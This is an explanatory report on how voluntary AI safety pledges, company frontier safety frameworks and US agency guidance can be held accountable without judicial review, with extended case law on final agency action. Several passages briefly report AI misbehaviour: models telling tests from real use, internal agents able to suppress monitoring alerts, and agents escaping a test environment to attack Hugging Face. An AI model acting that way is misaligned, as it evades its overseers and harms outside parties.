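# Holding nonbinding AI safety commitments and frameworks accountable without judicial review

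## What makes a commitment nonbinding, and what judicial review would add

Nonbinding AI safety commitments are written statements of how a company or government intends to handle the risks of advanced AI, including how to test a model before release and when to hold it back. They lack the force of law, so departing from one is not in itself illegal. Lawyers call such norms soft law. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant define soft law as any program that creates substantial expectations which the government cannot directly enforce. Their database holds 634 such programs on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onward.

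The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

When a US agency breaks a binding rule, someone harmed as a result can often seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government body acted lawfully. Someone who thinks an AI company has broken its own safety policy usually does not have this option and has to find another person or body to hear the complaint.

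### Three kinds of document

In the strict sense, government guidance is a public agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. The best-known US example on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is guidance in a looser sense. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate AI companies, and it gives organisations a voluntary method for finding and managing risks.

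Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law required a company to make. In July 2023, leading AI developers made a set of safety promises to the White House. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that officials and company executives negotiated these promises without public deliberation or legislation. More pledges followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and another White House accord followed in 2026.

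Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers publish how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

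These documents differ in who can change them and who can object. An agency can withdraw its guidance, but it answers to elected officials and sometimes to courts. A government can at least complain when a promise made to it is broken. A company writes its safety framework by itself, addresses it to nobody in particular and can rewrite it when it likes.

### Why governments and companies choose them

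The usual reason for making commitments nonbinding is speed. Gutierrez and Marchant note that regulation is slow and bureaucratic, while any organisation can write a soft-law program, revise it as conditions change and apply it across borders. This argument seems strong for frontier AI, where methods go out of date quickly. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A statute written a few years ago that fixed one testing method might now require a test that misses the danger. Voluntary work can also go further than the law does. Rost, a severe critic, grants that the leading developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

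A further argument, which is harder to test, is that legal exposure discourages candour. A company that expects each sentence to be used against it in a lawsuit has a reason to write less and to be vaguer. The worry has some basis. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the attorney general cited the company's own disclosure that AI agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But a company has less reason to keep a document accurate if nobody can use it against the company.

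Gutierrez and Marchant, who are broadly sympathetic to soft law, call the lack of enforcement its main weakness. About 30% of the programs in their database publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and a mention doesn't show that the mechanism works. Rost adds that AI companies themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Rost thinks competition makes this worse, because one company's weaker standards give its rivals a reason to weaken theirs. Critics of government guidance often have the opposite worry, that people will have to follow a document in practice although the agency never went through the procedure for making law.

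### What a court gives a challenger

Anthropic's dispute with the US military in 2026 illustrates what judicial review offers and its limits. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War (the newer name of the Department of Defense) from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. On March 3 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system.

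Anthropic sued on constitutional grounds and under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and when courts may review them. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most claims in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

The suit brought Anthropic's dispute before a neutral judge, Rita Lin. Inside the department, regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk that a supplier poses. The assessment of Anthropic came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, while he was negotiating the disputed contract with the company.

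It also forced the government to disclose the papers behind its decision, a record Lin called "slim". The entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Anthropic received no notice of the basis for those actions until after it sued.

With the papers on file, the court could test the government's reasons. Under the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, and an explanation that contradicts the evidence is one sign of this. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. His March 24 declaration dropped the claim, and the department's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a sabotaged update. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael had also emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close"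 to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

Lin held that the court should annul the designation and permanently bar agencies from carrying out the unlawful orders, but leave the department free to buy its AI from someone else.

A right to review does not guarantee a win, however. The department had made a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement statute, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, points to the extra deference the judges gave the department on national security and to their reading of the 2018 statute, under which a supplier's conduct can create a supply chain risk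 whatever the supplier's motive. Lin's ruling was still in effect that day, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic thus got opposite answers from two courts on nearly the same facts, but both courts gave written reasons, and the company can cite the D.C. Circuit dissent if it seeks further review.

### Why the APA does not reach a company's framework

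Anthropic could use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) because its opponent was the government. The United States Code defines an agency as an "authority of the Government of the United States". It classes corporations as "persons", which exclude agencies. A rule is a statement by an agency, and agency action means an agency's rule, order, licence, sanction or relief, or its failure to act.

A safety framework that a private developer writes is not a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and the developer takes no agency action when it amends or ignores the framework. The developer also does not have to provide notice and comment, the APA procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the important ones. The same is true of a company's promise to the White House, because the promise is still the company's own statement.

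Anthropic could go to court when the Department of War blacklisted it. When the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, outside observers said the changes weakened several commitments, but Rost notes that no external body could demand a justification or impose consequences.

Government guidance is different because an agency writes it. A court can generally review guidance that amounts to final agency action, the kind of decision the APA makes reviewable, but much guidance does not qualify.

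### Enforcement suits

Outside judicial review, courts hear cases about AI companies' safety promises in enforcement suits, where a regulator or attorney general sues a company for violating a statute. A voluntary promise can be important evidence in such a suit. A company that tells the public one thing about safety and does another may have broken a law against deception, even though no law required it to promise anything.

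The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI is an example. It concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

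Florida had sued OpenAI in June, similarly claiming that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe (Fortune, 2026). These are the states' allegations, not court findings.

An enforcement suit can have harsher consequences for a company than judicial review has for an agency, because it may end in civil penalties. Anyone can complain to an attorney general, but the attorney general decides whether to sue and when to settle. If a company rewrites a promise before departing from it, the state may have little basis for a suit.

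### Accountability without assuming a court

A court is only one place where people can call an organisation to account, so a broader definition of accountability is useful here. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits private companies. A forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and the actor may have taken on the obligation by choice, as with a voluntary audit.

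Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A potential forum could use the test results a company publishes, but no particular body has to examine them, and the company does not have to reply to anyone. Consultation does not count either, because it happens before a decision, while accountability mostly happens afterward.

Accountability also requires that consequences be possible. Bovens distinguishes real accountability from the "non-committal provision of information" by the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes it. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

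Rost applied this test to the White House and Seoul pledges and to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and rated their accountability "failing", the lowest of four grades. US regulation of medical devices that use AI got the top grade, largely because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before sale and can issue recalls. The gap is real, but "failing" may be somewhat too harsh, because Rost asks for an independent forum with "demonstrated enforcement", whereas Bovens asks only that consequences be possible and accepts informal ones such as bad publicity. But Bovens also doubts that interest groups and public panels are full accountability mechanisms, since they often cannot judge or sanction. The grades are also one analyst's judgement, and they predate California's suit.

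To map an arrangement, Bovens asks to whom the actor owes an account, who the actor is, what conduct the account covers and why the actor feels bound to give it. Documents that no court enforces call for a slightly different list, because often no forum exists until someone goes looking for one. Five questions cover the ground:

1. What is the standard? A forum needs something to measure conduct against. A promise to test every new model for a named danger gives it far more to work with than a promise to act responsibly.
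2. Who can see whether the company or agency met the standard? If outsiders know only what a developer chooses to disclose, they may never learn of a breach.
3. Who can complain, and to whom? A document is contestable when outsiders can challenge it and someone must answer them with reasons. Publishing an email address for feedback does not meet that test.
4. Who must answer? Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. The question also covers his point about why the actor feels bound, which for a nonbinding document may come down to a contract or a reputation.
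5. What follows from a breach? The result could be a penalty, a lost contract, a published finding or nothing at all, and it may come from a different body than the one that heard the complaint.

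## When a court will review a US agency's guidance

A company that wants to know how to get a US permit, or whether a new product is legal, will often find the answer in an agency memo, manual or letter rather than in a regulation. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

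Whether a court will review guidance depends mainly on two provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 553 sets out which documents an agency must open to public comment before issuing them, and section 704 limits judicial review to final agency action. A challenger typically argues that the agency broke section 553 by skipping public comment, but a judge will consider that argument only if the guidance counts as final agency action under section 704.

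### The exemption from public comment

Section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code requires notice and comment for new regulations but exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", which together cover all guidance.

The APA does not define "interpretive rule" or "policy statement," so lawyers usually rely on definitions from the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947). An agency issues an interpretive rule to tell the public how it reads the statutes and regulations it administers. It issues a policy statement to tell the public how it proposes to use a discretionary power. For example, a safety agency would be issuing an interpretive rule if it announced that the word "brake" in its regulations includes hand brakes, and a policy statement if it announced that it would inspect the largest factories first.

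The usual justification for the exemption is that guidance does not bind anyone, so a company that departs from it should get a fair hearing for its own approach. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a note in the Yale Law Journal, courts require that guidance impose no new obligations on the public and leave the agency's decision-makers free to exercise discretion. If a court finds that a document creates a "binding norm", it treats the document as an unlawfully issued regulation.

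The law on interpretive rules is less settled. According to Parrillo, courts more often than not let an agency apply an interpretive rule as rigidly as a regulation, on the theory that the underlying law already contained the requirement. In other cases, courts require the agency to keep an open mind about interpretive rules too.

### The two conditions for final action

The current test for finality comes from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). An agency's action generally has to meet two conditions:

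1. *Completion.* The action marks the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making process, so it is not tentative or a step on the way to a later decision.
2. *Legal consequences.* The action determines rights or obligations, or legal consequences will flow from it.

Earlier Supreme Court decisions gave more weight to practical effects, such as a direct and immediate effect on a company's daily business. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Bennett* effectively replaced that approach, although the Court presented its test as a synthesis of the older cases.

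In *Bennett*, ranchers who stood to lose water sued after the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that a federal irrigation project threatened endangered fish. The agency running the project was technically free to disregard the Service's opinion. But the opinion included a legal limit on harm to the fish, and anyone who ignored that limit risked civil and criminal penalties. The Court held that the opinion was final.

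Guidance can fail either condition for review. If an agency describes a document as its current thinking, it can argue that it has not finished deciding. If it adds that nobody has to comply, it can argue that no legal consequences follow. The same features exempt a policy statement from public comment. A challenger therefore has to show that the document binds people to get a hearing, and doing so goes a long way toward winning the case.

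### How courts have applied the test

The D.C. Circuit (2000) took a broad view of what makes guidance binding in *Appalachian Power v. EPA*. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on how often industrial plants with air pollution permits should monitor their emissions. State authorities issue most of these permits. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries objected that the EPA was using the guidance to make states demand more monitoring than existing regulations required.

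EPA replied that the document was neither final nor binding, and pointed to a paragraph in it to that effect. According to the law firm Honigman, the court dismissed the paragraph as "boilerplate" that EPA had put in all its guidance since 1991. The judges looked at how the agency used the document. In their view, guidance is binding in practice if, for example, the agency bases enforcement actions on it or leads state authorities to believe that it will reject permits that do not comply. Edwards (2000), writing for another law firm soon after the decision, thought this language would be useful in later disputes. According to ELR's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the court set the guidance aside for impermissibly broadening a 1992 rule.

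The same court was less receptive in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). EPA had issued guidance on permits for surface coal mines in Appalachia, including levels of dissolved salts in streams that it considered harmful. Mining companies and coal states argued that nobody could realistically get a permit without staying below those levels. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the court, accepted that companies might feel pressure to conform, but held that the guidance was not final because it had no legal effect. State authorities could ignore it, and no company could be liable merely for departing from it. A company that was denied a permit could sue then.

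It is hard to say how far the two decisions conflict. The 1998 document read as a set of commands and the coal guidance did not, so a judge could accept both results. But in 2000 the court gave great weight to what people expected EPA to do, while in 2014 it gave most weight to what the document legally required. Kavanaugh called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused".

Two years later, the Supreme Court found final action in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). A company wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps formally determined that the land contained waters protected by the Clean Water Act. The Corps argued that the company could apply for a permit and sue if refused, or start mining and defend itself if the government brought a case. The Court found neither alternative adequate. It also found that the determination had legal consequences, because one in the company's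 favour would have protected it from government enforcement for five years.

*Hawkes* was about one piece of land, so it did not settle how courts should treat general guidance, but it encouraged a more practical reading of *Bennett*. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, in the Michigan Law Review, describes a shift since *Hawkes* toward reviewing more administrative decisions.

The shift has been uneven. In *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to review a 2016 letter from the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The letter reversed the staff's 2009 advice that the rules on robocalls did not cover soundboard technology, which lets a telemarketer hold a conversation by playing recorded clips. The majority held that the letter failed the completion condition because it came from staff, and the commissioners remained free to take a different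 view. The dissenting judge, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that this "measures finality exclusively from the Commission's vantage point". The possibility that the commissioners might later disagree with their staff is of little use to a business that has to change its conduct now. But if every staff letter could lead to a lawsuit, staff would probably write fewer of them.

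The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been more willing to hear challenges. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), Texas, which bars people with felony convictions from some state jobs, challenged guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC had warned employers that refusing to hire anyone with a criminal record could be unlawful race discrimination. The court found the guidance final largely because it committed EEOC staff to a way of analysing complaints and described how employers could avoid liability. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), the same court reviewed the withdrawal of a "no-action letter", in which a financial regulator's staff had said they would not recommend enforcement against a prediction market. That decision is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's treatment of the FTC staff letter, so whether a court will hear a challenge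 can depend heavily on where the challenger sues.

The reasoning in *Texas v. EEOC* also creates a problem for accountability inside an agency. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* examined the EEOC, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and US Citizenship and Immigration Services, partly through interviews. Officials at all three believed that guidance has to bind frontline staff if the agency is to treat people consistently. If a court counts binding staff in this way against the agency, senior officials lose a way to control the decisions they have to answer for. The note recommends that courts consider guidance's effects on staff separately from its effects on the public, and check whether people can contest the guidance with someone higher up.

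Parsons describes a similar conflict between the D.C. and Ninth Circuits and proposes that courts review any guidance that has a substantial impact on people. Courts could then review the documents that matter most. But courts abandoned a similar test for deciding when an agency must seek public comment, and agencies would have a reason to say less if every influential document exposed them to a suit.

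### Recent rulings and a pending case

The clearest recent expansion of review is the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (May 18, 2026). Two companies sell modules that make a car's upper brake light pulse four times when the driver brakes. Federal standards require brake lights to be "steady burning" but do not define the term. After investigating for more than four years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to both companies in July 2023 that the modules made cars noncompliant and that it would warn the car dealers who buy them. A dealer who knowingly installs a noncompliant module risks a penalty of up to $27,874 each time.

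The trial judge dismissed the companies' suit, reasoning that lost sales are a practical harm and the letters had no legal consequences. The appeals court reversed, and all three judges agreed that NHTSA had finished deciding. The majority held that legal consequences followed because the agency had applied its reading of the law to a particular product, and because the threat of penalties would in effect stop dealers from installing it. Judge Jonathan Kobes dissented, pointing out that the two companies could still sell the modules, that NHTSA had not yet written to the dealers, and that a market's reaction to a regulator is not a legal consequence.

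The majority's approach seems closer to how businesses experience such a letter, since few dealers would risk nearly $28,000 for each brake light. But the court distinguished NHTSA's letters from "abstract, theoretical, or academic" statements about what the law means, so courts would probably still not review a general document that does not apply the law to anyone's product or conduct. The companies also won only a chance to argue their case, because the appeals court sent the dispute back without deciding whether pulsing lights are legal.

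The Fifth Circuit is the court most open to challenges against guidance, but it is not equally open to every kind of plaintiff. It applied *Bennett* strictly in an immigration case, *Sayegh v. Bondi*. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that two Venezuelans had received letters denying them asylum and telling them they could not appeal. The court held that the denials were not final agency action.

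A pending Supreme Court case could change the rule that an agency must complete its decision-making before a court will review its action. The Air Force disposes of old munitions by burning and detonating them on a beach in Guam, above the aquifer that supplies most of the island's drinking water. In 2021 it applied to Guam's environmental regulator to renew its permit. An environmental group, Prutehi Guåhan, sued because the Air Force had not first done a federal environmental review. The Ninth Circuit sided with the group. The government's *Prutehi Guahan Cert Extension Application* (2025) quotes the dissenting judge, who thought that submitting an application was "a far cry from final agency action".

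The question in the Supreme Court's *Dept. of Air Force v. Guahan* (2026) is whether such an application can be final. At the argument on October 7, the government's lawyer said it never can be, because it begins a regulatory process, according to Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether that meant nobody could ever get the Air Force's action reviewed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried that a late ruling could undo years of work. The justices appeared wary of shutting the group out, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*. They had not ruled by early December 2026, but a decision should come by the end of June 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Poised to Revisit NEPA and RCRA*. Although the dispute is not about guidance, a broad ruling for the group would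 make it harder for agencies to avoid review by pointing to a later stage.

### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Under any of these approaches, a court can find guidance too tentative to review even when nearly everyone it concerns follows it. Lawyers call such guidance "practically binding". Very little guidance reaches a judge, and Parrillo argues that the guidance that does is unrepresentative, because a company that depends on an agency for a licence has strong reasons not to sue it.

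Judges also look mainly at whether a document uses mandatory words such as "shall", and much less at how officials apply it. Parrillo found only one appellate decision that clearly relied solely on officials applying a document rigidly. A former head of civil enforcement at EPA told him that the agency's lawyers know to "put in boilerplate", which usually satisfies a court. A disclaimer like the one that failed in 2000 appears to work reasonably well when the rest of the text is also cautious.

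Parrillo studied what happens outside court. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. The study was for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. About 26% of the interviewees worked in agencies, 48% in industry and 19% in nonprofits and unions. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 had previously worked in an agency. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation and focused most on EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

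Companies often told Parrillo that they had no practical choice but to follow guidance. He traced the pressure to four features of regulation:

- *Approval in advance.* A company that needs a permit or a benefit wants a quick and favourable decision. If the outcome is uncertain and delay is expensive, it will do whatever the agency appears to want.
- *Continuous supervision.* A closely monitored company will sooner or later violate some part of a complicated body of law. It follows guidance partly to build up trust with officials before that happens.
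- *Compliance staff.* Many companies now employ people whose careers depend on good relations with regulators. Parrillo attributes their growing numbers more to federal sentencing guidelines and prosecutors than to the regulators themselves.
- *Enforcement after the fact.* A company weighs the chance of getting caught, the cost of a proceeding even if it wins, the chance of losing, and the penalty. In some fields it cannot get an independent official to examine an accusation without taking a prohibitive risk, so it tries to avoid being accused at all.

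The pressure was weaker where these features were mostly weak or absent. Interviewees gave OSHA's regulation of most employers and the FTC's consumer protection work as examples. NIST issues no permits and brings no enforcement cases, so by this reasoning its AI framework should put little pressure on developers unless some other body gives them a reason to follow it.

Many companies also want guidance. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), given to a House committee, reports that the lawyer for the home appliance manufacturers' association expected its members to be "cast adrift" without guidance. A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission recalled spending 30 hours a week answering questions by phone. This gave an advantage to the firms that called, whereas published guidance at least gives everyone the same answer.

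### Why officials rarely make exceptions

A company under pressure to follow guidance can still avoid doing so if it persuades the agency to make an exception. This possibility is the main reason for treating guidance as nonbinding, so it matters whether officials will really consider such requests. Parrillo found that some do and others do not.

Agencies resist letting companies depart from guidance partly because of outside pressure. When an agency makes an exception for one company, competitors complain that they are no longer competing on equal terms, and journalists, nonprofits and members of Congress may suspect favouritism. Other companies then ask for the same treatment, and officials can avoid all of these problems by refusing everyone.

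Parrillo prefers "principled flexibility", in which the agency gives written reasons for each exception, publishes them and applies the same exception to similar cases from then on. A company that is refused an exception can then compare its case with earlier ones, and a competitor can see why another company got one. But officials have to investigate each request and write up the result, and many agencies require a senior official to approve it. Senior officials have little time and often know less about the details than the staff who would have refused the request.

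Other obstacles would remain even if agencies had more money. Companies are reluctant to appeal to the superior of an official they will have to deal with again, and managers tend to back their subordinates. The difference between a regulation and guidance is not intuitive to many officials who are not lawyers, and training works best when the trainers sit close to the people making decisions, which is expensive. Enforcement offices also tend to be less flexible than offices that work with industry every day.

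Some officials refuse exceptions simply because they think the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling reason. An agency that does not intend to reconsider a policy has little excuse for avoiding public comment on it.

### Whether agencies avoid rulemaking on purpose

The legal scholar Robert Anthony argued in an influential 1992 article that agencies often intend their guidance to bind people and use disclaimers to hide this from courts. Caruso (2026) makes a version of this charge in *How agencies make law without making law*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that represents property owners and businesses against the government. Caruso writes that agencies use guidance to adopt policies they chose not to put through the proper process.

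Caruso's main example is Flowline Alaska, a family business that makes insulated pipe for oil fields. It bought 455 acres to expand, but the Army Corps of Engineers relied on a regional guidance document, the Alaska Supplement, to declare 200 of them protected under the Clean Water Act because they contained permafrost. The owner, Richard Schok, argued that the Corps should have followed a 1987 national manual, under which he said permafrost could not qualify as a wetland. He lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

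The case shows that guidance can stop a business from using its land. It is weaker evidence that guidance escapes review, because Schok did get into court, and it offers little evidence about why the Corps chose a guidance document. Caruso also reports that the number of catalogued federal guidance documents rose from more than 73,000 in fall 2020 to more than 107,000 in summer 2022. Some of the increase could reflect better cataloguing, and the count doesn't separate new obligations from answers to routine questions. Antitrust agencies published a draft of their revised merger standards in 2023 and took comments on it before finishing, so Caruso is wrong that they rewrote the standards "without a single public comment".

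Parrillo agrees with the critics that companies face real pressure to follow guidance, but he thinks officials' bad faith usually isn't the cause. Congress created most of the permit requirements and penalties that make companies comply, and these would have the same effect whatever officials intended. He argues that if knowing about the pressure counted as an unlawful intent to bind, many and perhaps most agencies could never issue guidance.

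Parrillo's interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works than of what officials intend. He started with contacts of the Administrative Conference and asked each person to suggest others, which is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people but does not produce a random sample. The conversations were unstructured, so they cannot show what share of guidance is coercive. Everyone he interviewed inside an agency was a career official, and few officials would volunteer that they had set out to evade the law. The interviews with outsiders partly make up for this, since they included 23 former political appointees from both parties and many industry lawyers with no reason to protect an agency. Reported pressure also varied with the structure of regulation, as his explanation predicts. This supports his case, although the evidence for the explanation and for the variation came from the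 same interviews.

The two positions are also less opposed than they look. An official can act in good faith and still choose guidance because it is easier to issue than a regulation and will change behaviour almost as much. Parrillo acknowledges this, but replies that the objection is then about whether the policy is important enough to need public comment, rather than whether the document binds anyone. That is a fair doctrinal distinction, but it would not satisfy a business owner who wanted a say before the policy took effect.

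The disagreement leads to different remedies. Caruso wants agencies to use notice and comment for any document that functions as a binding rule, and wants Congress to strike down more guidance. Parrillo warns that an agency without the resources for a full rulemaking may state no policy and decide each case privately, which would leave outsiders with even less to examine. A drug company executive told him he would rather know what FDA was thinking than "wait twenty years" for a regulation. Parrillo seems right about the risk for an agency with limited resources, but his argument is a weaker defense of an agency that has the time to take comments and prefers not to.

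### People whom regulation protects

Most of these disputes are about guidance that is too strict on companies, but guidance can also be too lenient, for example when an agency promises not to pursue certain violations. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argued in 2007 that in such cases the people a regulatory statute is meant to protect are in a worse position than the companies it regulates.

Suppose an environmental agency announces that it will treat small chemical leaks as a low priority. If the policy were too strict instead, a plant owner could wait for a penalty or a permit refusal and challenge that. A family living next to the plant has no such chance, because under the lenient policy the agency takes no action for them to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in an individual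 case. The family may not even learn that the agency made such a decision. Most people affected by lenient AI safety guidance would be in a similar position, since they do not build the models and have no application before an agency.

Public comment therefore matters more to the family than to the plant owner, because it may be the family's only chance to be heard. The family has a right to petition the agency for a different rule, but the agency may refuse.

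Parrillo explains that the D.C. Circuit lets people in the family's position challenge lenient guidance that is too rigid. The agency must then either take public comment or rewrite the document to allow for treating a company more strictly. But he doubts that the second option helps them much, because an agency reconsiders its guidance when someone asks it to in a particular case, and in most enforcement and permit proceedings nobody is there to speak for the neighbours.

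## Reforms that let people challenge guidance inside the agency

Someone who cannot get a court to review guidance can still ask the agency to change it. The family next to the chemical plant, for example, could write to the environmental agency and argue that small leaks deserve more attention. Since the 1990s, Congress, two presidents and several agencies have set up procedures for such requests. These procedures have mostly made requests easier to file, but few require an agency to answer.

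### The existing right to petition

Section 553(e) of the APA gives any interested person the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) notes that "rule" here includes interpretive rules and policy statements, so people can petition an agency about its guidance even though guidance is exempt from the public comment requirement.

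The right to petition is weak because the APA sets no deadline for the agency's decision. Section 555(e) requires an agency to give prompt notice of a refusal and briefly state its grounds, but this duty doesn't apply until the agency refuses. A petitioner can sue over unreasonable delay, though courts tend to be patient with agencies.

If the agency refuses, a court may not help much. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that judges can review a refusal to make a regulation, but only with great deference. An agency can also argue that refusing to withdraw nonbinding guidance has no legal consequences, and so fails the test in *Bennett v. Spear*. Section 553 also excludes some subjects, including military affairs, grants and government contracts.

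### The Food and Drug Administration's rule

FDA has gone further than the APA requires. In 1997 it wrote down its practices for issuing guidance. Congress made parts of them law the same year and told FDA to follow with a regulation, as the Office of Management and Budget (2007) notes in its *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices*. FDA did so in *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000). The regulation is now 21 CFR 10.115, *Good guidance practices* (2019).

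The rule sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a statute or regulation, policy changes that are more than minor, and complex scientific or highly controversial issues. Level 2 covers everything else, namely existing practices and minor changes.

FDA posts drafts of Level 1 guidance online, announces them in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and invites comments. It reviews the comments before issuing a final version, and may also hold public meetings or take the draft to an advisory committee. In February 2026, for instance, FDA opened a docket for *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft on developing individualised therapies for genetic conditions. In its *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024), FDA considers 60 to 90 days long enough for comments on most Level 1 drafts. It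 puts Level 2 guidance into effect straight away and takes comments afterward.

FDA can also skip advance comment on a Level 1 document if it decides that comment is not feasible or appropriate. It expects to do this when public health requires speed, when a statute, executive order or court order requires immediate action, and when the new policy is less burdensome and still consistent with public health. The people whom regulation protects have most reason to worry about lenient guidance, but under the third exception they may get to comment only once it is in force. FDA itself judges whether the policy is consistent with public health. In late 2023 the agency said it might use its faster procedures for more kinds of guidance. Some commenters objected, and the final report kept to the same three situations.

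Anyone can comment on any FDA guidance at any time, according to FDA's *Background* page. Under the rule, people outside the agency can also suggest that it revise or withdraw a document and explain why, or submit a draft of guidance they want it to issue. Any affected party can use these options, so a patients' group has the same formal access as a drug manufacturer. The agency also publishes yearly lists of planned topics, such as its drug centre's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), and takes comments on them.

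FDA reviews comments and revises the document "when appropriate", but the rule does not require it to reply. When commenters asked in 2024 for an explanation of rejected suggestions, FDA declined to give the detailed responses it gives for regulations, because they would take more resources and could delay guidance. It said it would generally describe the main themes of the comments, and any noteworthy changes, when it announces a final document. A patients' group could therefore learn what FDA changed without learning why FDA rejected its argument, so the process falls short of making guidance contestable.

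A separate procedure covers misuse of guidance, such as when an FDA reviewer rejects a company's method of testing a drug only because guidance recommends another one. The company can complain that the reviewer is treating guidance as binding. Under the FDA rule, it should contact the reviewer's supervisor, and then the next supervisor up. It can also ask the ombudsman of the centre or office for help. If it is still not making progress, it can ask the agency-wide Office of the Chief Mediator and Ombudsman to step in.

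This procedure at least tells people whom to approach. But it starts with the supervisor of an official the company will have to deal with again, and Parrillo found companies reluctant to make that kind of appeal. The rule does not let the ombudsman overrule anyone, and it covers only complaints that staff did not follow the procedures or that they treated guidance as binding. Someone who thinks the guidance is wrong has to use the suggestion process and hope for a response.

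### The 2007 White House bulletin

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drew on FDA's rule when it wrote its 2007 bulletin for the rest of the executive branch. The bulletin does not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

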